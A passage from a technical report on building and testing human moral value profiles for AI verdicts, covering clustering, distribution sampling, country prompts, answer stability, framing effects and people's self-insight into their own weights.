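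Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that members' profiles were closer to their group's than to a single consensus. One would expect this from almost any way of grouping similar people, and giving each of the 876 people their own group would fit perfectly. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) addresses this problem with two measures. Representativeness is how well the profiles match the preferences of the people assigned to them, and conciseness is how different the profiles are from one another. An extra group isn't worth adding if it barely improves representativeness and sharply lowers conciseness.

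A limit on distance also doesn't guarantee that members will accept the verdicts. Someone with a loyalty weight of 0.28 might join a group at 0.31 and then find that its verdict in the expense case is the opposite of theirs.

Developers can also cluster people by value profile, a text description of a person's values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* started with 100 descriptions inferred from past ratings. A model predicted people's ratings under each description, and a program searched for the set of two, four or eight descriptions that best explained everyone's ratings when each person was assigned one description from the set. New people joined the cluster whose description best fitted a few of their ratings. The method works even if no two people have rated the same items.

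Two clusters kept 60% of the useful information in individual profiles for chatbot toxicity and 51% for US survey questions. Eight clusters did about as well as a separate profile for each person. The main split on toxicity was between people who tolerate offensive language and people who are sensitive to possible harm. These clusters cut across demographic groups, and two of them predicted ratings better than country did. Clustering worked less well on hate speech and ValuePrism. The ValuePrism "raters" were values rather than people, so this work doesn't show how many clusters a community's moral judgments would need.

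After clustering, the developer still has to decide whose profile to use. A model advising an individual can use the profile of that person's cluster, but a single verdict for the company requires a vote between clusters, with each cluster's vote weighted by its size.

### Drawing profiles from a distribution

Russo and colleagues built the most complete example of a community distribution from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge whether they behaved acceptably. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, had a model rewrite them in neutral language, and kept only those that a model could no longer identify as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma, with a written reason for each judgment.

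They then asked models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. Without value profiles, a panel of different models came closest, missing the human share by 22 percentage points on average. Giving a model users' ages and genders didn't help. The models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the value mentions in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for people.

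Russo and colleagues reduced Kaleido's thousands of value expressions to a list of 60 values. They used a computer to group similar expressions into 73 clusters, which five annotators then refined. The initial clusters overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The final list still has care, compassion, nurturing, sensitivity and thoughtfulness as separate values, which risks the splitting bias. The published list has only 59 entries, and the missing one is probably honesty, which is among the ten values people mentioned most.

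Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human reasons, and turn the counts into shares.
2. For each topic, fit a separate set of shares using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that sum to 1. A setting called α controls how close they stay to the overall shares.
3. For each dilemma, draw as many profiles from its topic as there were human judgments. Each profile gives weights to a few values, such as the top three.
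4. Put one profile in each prompt and ask for a verdict and a reason.

Russo and colleagues set α to 10, which lets a value's share differ widely between topics. The standard deviation of that share is √(m(1 − m)/(α + 1)), where m is the value's overall share. Autonomy, the value people mentioned most, has an overall share of 5.5%, so before the method uses any data from a topic, autonomy's share in that topic has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points.

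The profiles cut the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 points to 5 in the dilemmas that divided people most. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that split its answers evenly would also do well on those dilemmas. If the human majority is between 50% and 60%, an even split is never off by more than ten points. Over all the dilemmas, though, an even split would miss by about 25 points, so the overall improvement must come from more than added randomness. Russo and colleagues took the value shares from the same dilemmas they used for the test, which may have helped.

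Russo and colleagues also tried profiles based on moral foundations, first by having GPT-4 assign each of the 60 values to one of six foundations and then by using a dictionary of moral words. Neither version improved on the existing methods. They conclude that specific values guide a model better than broad categories.

The method's weights are counts of mentions, which are a poor measure of how much weight people give a value. Suppose a community gives honesty and loyalty equal weight, but honesty is at stake in 80 dilemmas and loyalty in 20. If people mention whatever is at stake, honesty gets four times as many mentions. The weighted sum multiplies each weight by the value's relevance, so a developer who used shares of mentions as weights would count what is at stake twice. People may also leave out values that they take for granted. Few will mention nonviolence in an argument about chores,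 but most would put it ahead of punctuality if the two conflicted.

This matters less for Russo and colleagues' purpose, since recording which values people bring up is a sensible way to broaden a model's reasons. For a weight profile, the verdicts in the same data would be better. A regression on dilemmas where honesty conflicts with loyalty would show which one people usually favor.

Drawing values from a topic's shares also loses patterns among the values, such as people who put family first usually putting loyalty second. If the developer has real individual profiles, drawing from those is safer. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* used 100 inferred profiles at a time to predict how often raters would agree about an item. The predictions were significantly related to actual agreement on two of three datasets, but they explained less than a fifth of the variation.

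### Naming a country in the prompt

An easier approach is to tell the model which country to represent and rely on what it learned in training. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 World Values Survey questions across 13 combinations of country and language. Each prompt named no country, said the user was from the country, asked the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

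They measured the gap between the model's answer and the country's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap compared with asking in English without a country:

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
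| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but it only reduced GPT-5.4's gap from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because each model gave one answer per question, and any single answer leaves a gap of 0.5 when a country is evenly split on a yes-or-no question. Gemini's score covers only the 79% of questions for which it gave a usable answer.

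The improvements were largest for questions about religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They were small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States, and for questions about trust in institutions and democracy. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models capture the broad contrasts between countries better than the finer differences. Three smaller models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi did no better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting answers in those languages.

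*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reviews several studies in which naming a country reduced cultural bias but did not remove it. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) averages over several descriptions of the imagined respondent, such as "average person" and "typical human being", because the wording affects the answers.

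A country prompt therefore gets the model's impression of a country, which may be a stereotype. If survey data exist, a developer should use those instead. Even accurate national figures describe residents as a group, so applying them to one resident would repeat the mistake of the average profile.

### Who is missing

The Reddit judgments come from people who are online and comfortable discussing private conflicts in public. Only 7.2% of the original posts passed the filtering test of no longer looking like forum posts, so the remaining dilemmas may differ from the forum's usual ones, which already differ from those that come up in a workplace or a hospital.

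Official consultations also miss many residents. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that 137,622 people, or about 6.5% of residents, voted in Paris's 2023 participatory budget, one of the most successful of its kind. They cite evidence that low turnout in such votes benefits wealthier citizens.

The World Values Survey is much stronger on this point because it uses nationally representative samples. Its seventh wave has 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). That leaves out most countries and everyone who has reached adulthood since 2022. The wave also averages fewer than 1,500 respondents per country, so a minority making up 2% of the population would have about 29. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error for that group could reach 18 percentage points.

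A biased sample can reverse a community's verdict. In the company, the average profile favors not reporting as long as the loyalty-first group makes up more than about 38% of the sample. If those employees are less willing to answer questionnaires and make up only 25% of the sample, loyalty's average weight drops to 0.2625 and the verdict changes. The developer can correct this by giving their answers more influence, but must know the group's true size or the size of a closely related group, such as a department or an age group.

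A small sample can also mislead by chance. If the company had thousands of employees, split 55 to 45 in the same way, the developer would need a random sample of about 180 to be reasonably sure which side of the threshold the average falls on. Finding out which verdict most employees favor would take about 380, because 55% is close to half. Neither a larger sample nor reweighting can account for people who never appear in the data, such as night-shift workers without a company email address, so the developer has to go and ask them.

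## Measuring stability and sensitivity to wording

A weight profile is only useful if the person would give much the same answers on another day, or to the same questions in different words. In most elicitation studies, researchers ask each question once, so they can't tell a firm priority from a passing mood. A developer has to ask some of the questions again to find out.

### How to repeat a question

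People who recognize a question may repeat their earlier answer from memory, so researchers need to disguise the repeats. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) hid six repeated pairs of kidney patients among the 60 pairs in each session. Between repeats, they randomly swapped the patients' sides of the screen and shuffled the list of features. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) changed the characters' names when they showed people the same dilemmas a week later.

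Different kinds of repetition reveal different problems:

| What changes between the two questions | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and both are in one session | A slip, tiredness or a close call |
| Nothing, but a week passes | Any of those, a different mood or a change of mind |
| The sides of the screen | A habit of choosing the left or right option |
| The wording, but not the facts | Sensitivity to wording |
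| The case that comes just before | Influence from the earlier case |

The other comparisons need the identical repeats as a baseline. If people change 12% of their answers when the question is identical and 20% when it is reworded, the rewording accounts for only the extra eight percentage points. One person answers too few repeated questions for us to detect a difference of that size, so measuring it requires a pilot with many people.

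Repeating a question in identical words can also miss a wording effect completely. Someone may always approve of a plan described by the lives it saves and always reject the same plan described by the deaths it allows, so both answers would be stable. According to a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, moral intuitions can likewise each be stable even when they contradict one another.

The usual measure is response stability, the share of repetitions in which a person gives their most frequent answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score with two options is 50%, but a person who answers by flipping a coin averages 75% over two repetitions and 62% over ten. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of repetitions.

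Instability is also easy to confuse with the chance that two answers differ. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time is 14% unstable, but two of their answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

### How often people change their answers

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analyzed only people who gave at least half of the requested answers, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed about 10% to 18% of their answers, although the averages they list for individual pairs range only from 10% to 14%. Some people's answers to a controversial pair were no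 more stable than coin flips, while five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

People seem to have changed their answers because the choices were close, rather than because they rushed. In the larger study, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers, a smaller gap between the two patients' total scores went with lower stability on the controversial pairs (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability). This supports the concern that the most informative questions in active learning get the least reliable answers.

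*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Each session included six repeated pairs, shown twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The many people who dropped out or failed attention checks might have been less consistent, so these figures could understate how inconsistent ordinary users are.

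Both teams also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models from two of a person's sessions made the same prediction for 79.6% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap is not a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and the models of one person used a single session each. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed a fixed rule without mistakes, models from two sessions of the same simulated person still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the apparent change between a person's sessions could therefore come from fitting a model to just 60 answers.

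Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less (the rank correlation between agreement and elapsed time was −0.12). Random error would lower agreement equally whatever the gap, so this suggests a little real drift in addition to a lot of random error.

They then divided people into four groups by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict than the 147 who were stable on both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group with a small neural network trained on each person's own choices, and five points higher with a language model trained on everybody's choices. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer to a case 86% of the time, even a perfect model of their priorities will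 be wrong 14% of the time. In three of four tests, errors for the people who were unstable on both measures also grew with the time since training, which is a reason to renew their profiles more often.

People who answer consistently may still misreport their own weights. Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions to score the importance of each feature, then compared the scores with the importance estimated from their choices. The mismatch was largest among people with stable answers, who relied on only a few features but said that several others mattered too. The difference between groups was borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of scoring them.

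### A change of mind or noise

If someone changes their answer to a case after thinking about it, the profile should follow the new view, but if they were tired or distracted, it should average the answers or ignore the bad ones. Keswani and colleagues call the first kind of change legitimate and the second arbitrary, and argue that researchers often can't tell the two apart from choices alone. For example, people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about, or perhaps because they had grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient.

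A third session can help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. If a person chooses each option with fixed odds and happens to answer differently in the first two sessions, the third answer is equally likely to match the first or the second, whatever the odds are. After a real change of mind, it should usually match the second. If a person changed 20 answers between the first two sessions and repeated at least 15 of the new answers in the third, noise would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result only about 2% of the time.

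Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong studied six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, in three sessions held six to eight days apart. In the first two sessions, 288 people rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should act. Between those sessions, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint and another 11% moved onto or off it. Ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.66, in the same range as retest figures for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

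Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of reasoned change and found few. People who had reversed their judgment of a dilemma had almost five times the odds of reversing it again a week later, which is the opposite of what a lasting change of mind would produce. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking poorly predicted who changed. About 16% of people reported changing their mind after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Noise was probably the main cause of the reversals, although the study can't rule out real changes by some people.

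For an individual profile, the simplest check is to show the person both answers and ask which one they stand by and why. Someone might explain that they hadn't considered what the friend's family would lose. People can invent reasons afterward, so the explanation is more convincing if they give the new answer again in a third session. If they do, the developer should fit the weights to the later answers only. If the person has no explanation, the developer should keep both answers in the data so that the fitted weight reflects the person's uncertainty.

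### Wording and order

The best-known wording effect comes from a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described a program as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same program as letting 400 people die, only 22% did.

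In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (Cohen's d) when each participant saw one wording and 0.67 when each saw both, but the two figures use different formulas and aren't directly comparable. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the 0.50 figure to 0.22.

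If half of a group approves of an action under one wording, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations would raise approval to about 59%, and a shift of 0.50 would raise it to 69%. The lower estimate is probably closer to the truth, but it is rough because the correction adds 93 estimated results to the real ones. The effects were similar for students and nonstudents, and for online and in-person studies.

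It's less clear how far these numbers apply to everyday cases. The disease problem and its variants supplied about 85% of the results in one of the main comparisons. Effects were slightly smaller when no lives were at stake (0.43 compared with 0.51), but the difference wasn't significant and rested on only 25 results without a risk to life. In the expense case, a developer could test the effect directly by telling some people that silence means "your friend keeps their job" and others that reporting means "your friend loses their job."

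A comparison between groups also can't show how many individuals the wording affects. In the disease problem, at least 50% of people would have to answer the two wordings differently to produce the gap between 72% and 22%. The share could be as high as 94% if some people shift in the unusual direction. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue for testing the same people under both versions. They tested four kinds of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

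People also judge a dilemma differently depending on which one they read first, and expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that order and wording effects were no smaller among people with high levels of academic expertise, even expertise on the issues in the dilemmas. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by asking only ethicists. Randomizing the order for each person prevents it from biasing a community's average, but each individual profile still reflects the order that person saw.

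### Asking about people, machines or programmers

Researchers can ask what someone would do, what is right, or what an AI should do, and the answers may differ. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, warned that such variations could make studies hard to compare. The meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues has this problem. It excludes studies that ask only for a preference, yet it includes the disease problem, where people are asked which program they "favor", and that isn't clearly a question about right and wrong.

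Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested the choice of agent on 1,002 US adults. Everyone read about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless somebody diverted it onto a track where it would kill one. Four groups judged different agents:

| Agent | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
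| A repair robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, who decide how to program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

(For the engineers, the questions were about programming the robot to divert the train.)

People judged the robot and the repairman similarly, but they were less willing to sacrifice the one miner when the description mentioned the engineers. The largest gap was 13.4 points, between the robot and the engineers, on what the agent should do (p = 0.001). The 7.8-point difference between the repairman and the engineers was not quite significant (p = 0.058). Chen and Xie suggest that people were less willing because programming turns a tragic exception into a policy for every future case, or because they object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. The study used one extreme dilemma, so it doesn't establish how people would judge an AI that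 advises on expense claims.

Telling people about a robot's design doesn't always change how they judge its behavior. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* varied the ground rule that a robot supposedly followed and found no overall difference in how people rated its behavior across seven scenarios.

The same person can also give opposite verdicts when asked "Is it permissible?" and "Should they do it?" In the mine train study, 89 people answered that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it. They may sincerely believe that every option was wrong. A developer who recorded only one answer would misrepresent about 9% of the participants.

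The study also suggests that the order of tasks may affect value ratings. After judging the train case, people rated how important purity was for evaluating humans and for evaluating AI. All four groups rated it higher for AI, but the average difference was 1.85 points among those who had just judged the repairman and 1.33 among those who had judged the robot. This result was exploratory, but it takes no extra effort to ask for value ratings before showing any cases.

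The safest wording matches the model's job. If the model will advise employees, people should judge what the employee ought to do. If it will decide cases by itself, they should judge what the company's AI ought to decide, and the question should include the fact that the company has set the AI's rules. Repeating a few cases with the other wording would show whether the same weights can be used for both jobs.

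### Are these effects too small to matter?

Some philosophers accept that framing effects exist but still consider moral judgments reliable enough. McDonald and colleagues discuss a 2016 meta-analysis by Joanna Demaree-Cotton, which estimated that about 80% of people's moral intuitions don't change with the framing. A corrected effect of 0.22 seems to support these philosophers' view, since most people would give the same verdict under either wording.

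McDonald and colleagues reply that the 80% came from subtracting one group's percentage from another's, so people who shift in opposite directions cancel out. They also argue that the acceptable level of unreliability depends on the stakes. An error rate that is harmless in a thought experiment may be far too high when someone could lose a friend or a job over a mistaken judgment.

Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change the strength of an intuition even if its direction stays the same. This matters more for weights than for simple verdicts. For someone who rates the other three values at 6 out of 10, raising loyalty from 7 to 8 reverses the verdict in the expense case, although loyalty is the highest-rated value both times.

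Both sides are right about some cases, because a change of wording affects the verdict only if it shifts a person's measured weight past the point where the verdict flips. An ordinary change of wording won't affect the verdict on the expense claims for a person whose loyalty weight is 0.15 or 0.50, but it easily could for a person at 0.30.

### From an uncertain weight to an uncertain verdict

Suppose a developer estimates someone's loyalty weight at 0.32, with a standard error of 0.05, and the other three values share the rest equally. The verdict is against reporting the friend, because the estimate is above the threshold of 0.294. But it is above by only 0.026, or about 0.52 standard errors. If the error is normally distributed, there is about a 30% chance that the true weight is below the threshold, in which case the verdict should have been to report.

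The same calculation works for the whole sum:

chance of the wrong sign = Φ(−|S| / SE)

Here SE is the standard error of S, and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given number. In the example, S is −0.029 and its standard error is 0.057, which again gives 30%. When several weights are uncertain, their errors can't be combined as if they were independent, because the weights have to sum to 1. It is easier to draw a new sample from the person's answers, with repeats allowed, then refit the weights and recalculate S. After a thousand rounds, the share of results with the opposite sign to the original S estimates the risk.

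Errors in the model's relevance scores also raise the chance of a wrong verdict. If each of the four scores in the expense case has an independent standard error of 0.1, that chance rises from 30% to about 35%. The person's weights are still the larger source of error here, but better relevance scores could help more when the weights are already precise.

More answers reduce random error, but slowly. To bring the risk in the example down to 10%, the standard error would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.02, which takes about six times as many answers. A 5% risk would take about ten times as many. If the original weight came from 20 pairs of cases, reaching those levels would take roughly 120 or 200 pairs, far more than most people would answer for one verdict.

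Extra answers to the same wording don't reduce the error caused by that wording. Suppose the choice of wording typically moves the loyalty weight up or down by 0.03. Even with unlimited answers to a single version, the chance of a wrong verdict in this case would stay at about 19%. Spreading the questions over four versions would halve the wording error and lower that minimum to about 4%, as long as the four versions don't all shift the weight in the same direction.

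### When to ask again and when to withhold a verdict

Boerstler and colleagues conclude that one session is enough when people's priorities are clear, or when 80% to 90% stability is acceptable. They recommend asking again when the questions are difficult and the decision is serious. A developer can find the difficult questions by fitting weights to the answers from the first session and picking the pairs with the smallest gap in total score.

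Asking a question three times is usually worthwhile, but asking it more often adds little. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time, and the majority of five will match it 98% of the time. For someone who gives their usual answer only 60% of the time, those figures are 65% and 68%. That person is close to undecided, and the profile should record this instead of forcing a choice.

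For a set of 30 pairs, a reasonable plan is to hide about six repeats in the first session and ask the closest six to ten pairs again a week later, rewording half of them. The remaining effort is better spent on new pairs, which help estimate the weights across a wider range of cases. A third session is worthwhile if many answers change and it matters whether the person has changed their mind.

The model should report its confidence along with the verdict. In the example, it could tell the person that there is about a 70% chance that their priorities favor not reporting the friend, and that the answer depends on how much weight they give to loyalty. If that estimate covers only random error in the person's answers, the model should add that the true uncertainty is larger.

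Whether the model should withhold its verdict depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong verdict is k times as bad as asking the person, the model should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1/k. For a verdict that could get a friend fired, k might be 5, so the limit would be 20% and the model should ask. For a casual opinion with a k of 2, the limit is 50% and the model can always answer.

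Asking a person is useful only if they have a settled view. If they have judged nearly the same case several times and split their answers evenly, another answer will be no more informative than a coin flip. The model should then set out the considerations on each side and leave the decision to them.

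## Testing whether a profile gives verdicts the person accepts

Suppose someone would not report the friend in the expense case, but a model with their weight profile recommends reporting. Either the weights misdescribe the person or the model isn't following the weights. A developer can usually find out which by calculating S from the profile and comparing the formula's verdict with the model's:

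| Person's verdict | Formula's verdict | Model's verdict | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't report | Don't report | Report | The model isn't following the weights |
| Don't report | Report | Report | The weights or the relevance scores are wrong |
| Don't report | Report | Don't report | The profile is wrong, but the model ignored it |

The last combination is easy to miss because the person gets the verdict they wanted. If a program calculates S outside the model, the model can't ignore the weights, so a wrong verdict must come from the weights, the scores or the formula. Asking the person to score the stakes in the case then helps find the error. If their scores and weights give the right verdict, the problem is the model's scores.

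### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists check a person's stated weights against their judgments with policy capturing. They vary the relevant facts, or cues, from case to case and fit a regression to the person's judgments, much as the methods for past verdicts do. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* describes using policy capturing to infer which facts in a patient's description affect a doctor's diagnosis. The fitted model can predict the diagnoses accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking.

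When cues are correlated, different measures of a cue's importance often differ. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression weight, which is the expected change in the judgment for each unit of the cue. Raw weights also suit a weighted sum, because the ratio of two raw weights is the rate at which one cue trades off against the other.

Self-insight is how well the weights people report match the weights inferred from their judgments. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite older work such as Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992) and conclude that people have partial self-insight, and that it depends on how researchers measure it.

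Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, tested self-insight in school choice. In their first study, 191 people chose between three imaginary high schools 14 times, using seven facts such as graduation rate and average test score. They then estimated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each fact. The correlation between these stated weights and the weights revealed by their choices averaged 0.52 in that study, and between 0.34 and 0.54 across all four studies. Stated and revealed weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of decisions. Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights, so even perfect self-insight wouldn't produce a correlation of 1. Simulated people who followed the stated weights exactly had an average correlation of 0.79.

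Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-insight. In three of their studies, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or movies to watch, each described by nine attributes. The correlation between the weights a person stated and those fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 with those people excluded.

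Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, and found that only 40% of people used a full weighted sum. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, which may have made people's reports look less accurate than they were. In two further studies, observers saw all of a participant's choices and could earn money by describing the weights behind them. The observers were less accurate than the participants, so participants seem to have known something about their weights that they didn't learn from watching their own choices.

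The correlations in the school and home studies measure different things. In the home study, Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights within each person, so people score well if they know that size matters more to them than traffic. In the school study, Cash and Oppenheimer compared people with one another on each attribute, so the correlation is high only if those who say they care most about graduation rates do care more than others. A weighted sum depends on the ratios between one person's weights, so the results for homes and movies are more relevant to whether stated weights give that person the right verdict. The school results help more in judging whether a stated profile can tell two people apart.

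Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. People may have little insight into why they choose the foods they do, but 27 choices may also be too few to identify anyone's top attribute out of nine.

None of these studies involved moral judgments, where people have more reason to overstate how much they care about respectable values. In the repeated kidney choices, even people with stable answers named as important several features that hardly affected their decisions. Stated weights are a reasonable starting point for a moral profile, but they need testing against the person's judgments.

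### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied how well people's stated priorities match the way they rate AI responses. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was for an AI's responses to have attributes such as being factual, safe or creative. Each participant then held several conversations, with a median of six. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message and the participant scored every answer. The analysis covered seven attributes, 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

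To find out whether people rewarded the attributes they called important, Chen and colleagues needed a way to score each response on each attribute. They compared three:

| How they scored an attribute | Example for safety | Link between stated priority and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One text measure | Number of caution phrases | 0.00 |
| A mix of 12 text features | Features that predicted how safe people found a response | 0.33 |
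| Other people's perceptions | How safe other participants found the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

The last column, averaged over all seven attributes, shows how many more rating points people gave for a standard increase in an attribute when their stated priority for it was one standard deviation higher. People favored models that others perceived as strong on the attributes they prioritized, but they didn't favor responses that scored higher on the text measures. The link with others' perceptions disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute, so it wasn't just a general preference for good models.

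Many of the text measures were poor. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalized words, and it was almost unrelated to how factual people found a response. Stated and revealed weights can therefore differ because the researcher measured the attributes badly, even when people know what they want. The same could happen with moral verdicts if the model's relevance scores are wrong. Some of the perception scores' advantage may come from having less noise, since they average many people's opinions and describe whole models instead of single responses.

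Response length had the strongest influence on ratings, although the survey hadn't asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. People's relative priorities didn't predict how much weight they gave length, but those whose written comments in earlier conversations had asked for shorter answers gave it less. A developer building a moral profile could likewise follow a general rating of honesty with a concrete question, such as whether the person would report a friend over $50.

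People differed in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's weights. Chen and colleagues estimated the weights separately from two random halves of each person's conversations, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average. Simulated people with stable differences of a realistic size gave correlations between 0.006 and 0.044, so the low figure doesn't mean that people lack stable preferences. If the simulated figure for length, 0.044, is right and every conversation is equally informative, each person would need roughly 65 conversations before half of the variation in estimated weights reflected real differences between people.

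Personal information improved predictions very little. A model trained on everyone's ratings put pairs of responses in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding personal information of any kind raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, and people's stated priorities gave no detectable improvement. A better model of the average person, which used no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

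These results are about AI responses in general and may not hold for moral verdicts. Most people prefer a relevant answer to an irrelevant one, so a model of the average person can predict many ratings without knowing who is rating. In a close moral case, two people may want opposite verdicts, so a personal profile could help more. Ordinary conversations also reveal less about a trade-off than 20 or 30 pairs of cases written to measure it. A developer should still check whether a personal profile does better than a good model of the average person.

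Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants about 22 months later. They showed people the instructions they had written in 2023 for how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is encouraging, but agreeing with one's own words is an easy test. When given the option to edit the instructions, 46.8% did. The edits averaged 121 characters, which Kirk and colleagues describe as small, but that is about 20 words, enough to add an exception or reverse a priority.

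The same people then talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic version of Llama. Kirk and colleagues had trained the second on all the PRISM ratings pooled, and the third to adapt to each person's own ratings as well. The fourth had a description of the person in its prompt. On a 100-point scale, people rated the model adapted to their own ratings 5.8 points above the generic one, and the model trained only on the pooled ratings 4.3 points above it. Adapting to a person's own ratings therefore added only about 1.5 points.

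The model with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the generic one, largely because its responses were shorter. This is only weak evidence against putting value profiles in prompts, because the descriptions contained demographic details and sometimes a summary of past preferences, but no value weights.

### Whether the model follows the weights

An accurate profile is useful only if the model follows it. *VALUEFLOW* used its four graded phrases to steer ten models on 32 values, rights and duties, and measured how strongly the responses expressed each one. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 shifted a lot in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 shifted much less, especially when the prompt called for rejecting a value such as benevolence. This limitation matters less here because the lowest weight in a profile is zero, which never requires a model to reject a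 value, but it could still cause problems for someone who gives care very little weight.

Combining several values was harder. When the prompt set one value at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2, the value at +2 largely determined the response. Some values with a positive target became weaker if they conflicted with the +2 value. In the expense case, such a model might treat the highest weight as an instruction to put that value first. If a person's weights were 0.28 for loyalty and 0.24 for each other value, the model would then protect the friend, although the formula favors reporting.

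These experiments measured the values a response expresses, not the action it recommends. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested choices of action, using 15,000 questions based on 3,000 situations from Reddit. Each question offered four actions that represent different values. When asked for the action that best reflected a given value, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell most, by 3.9 percentage points on average and by 6.6 for the value of achievement.

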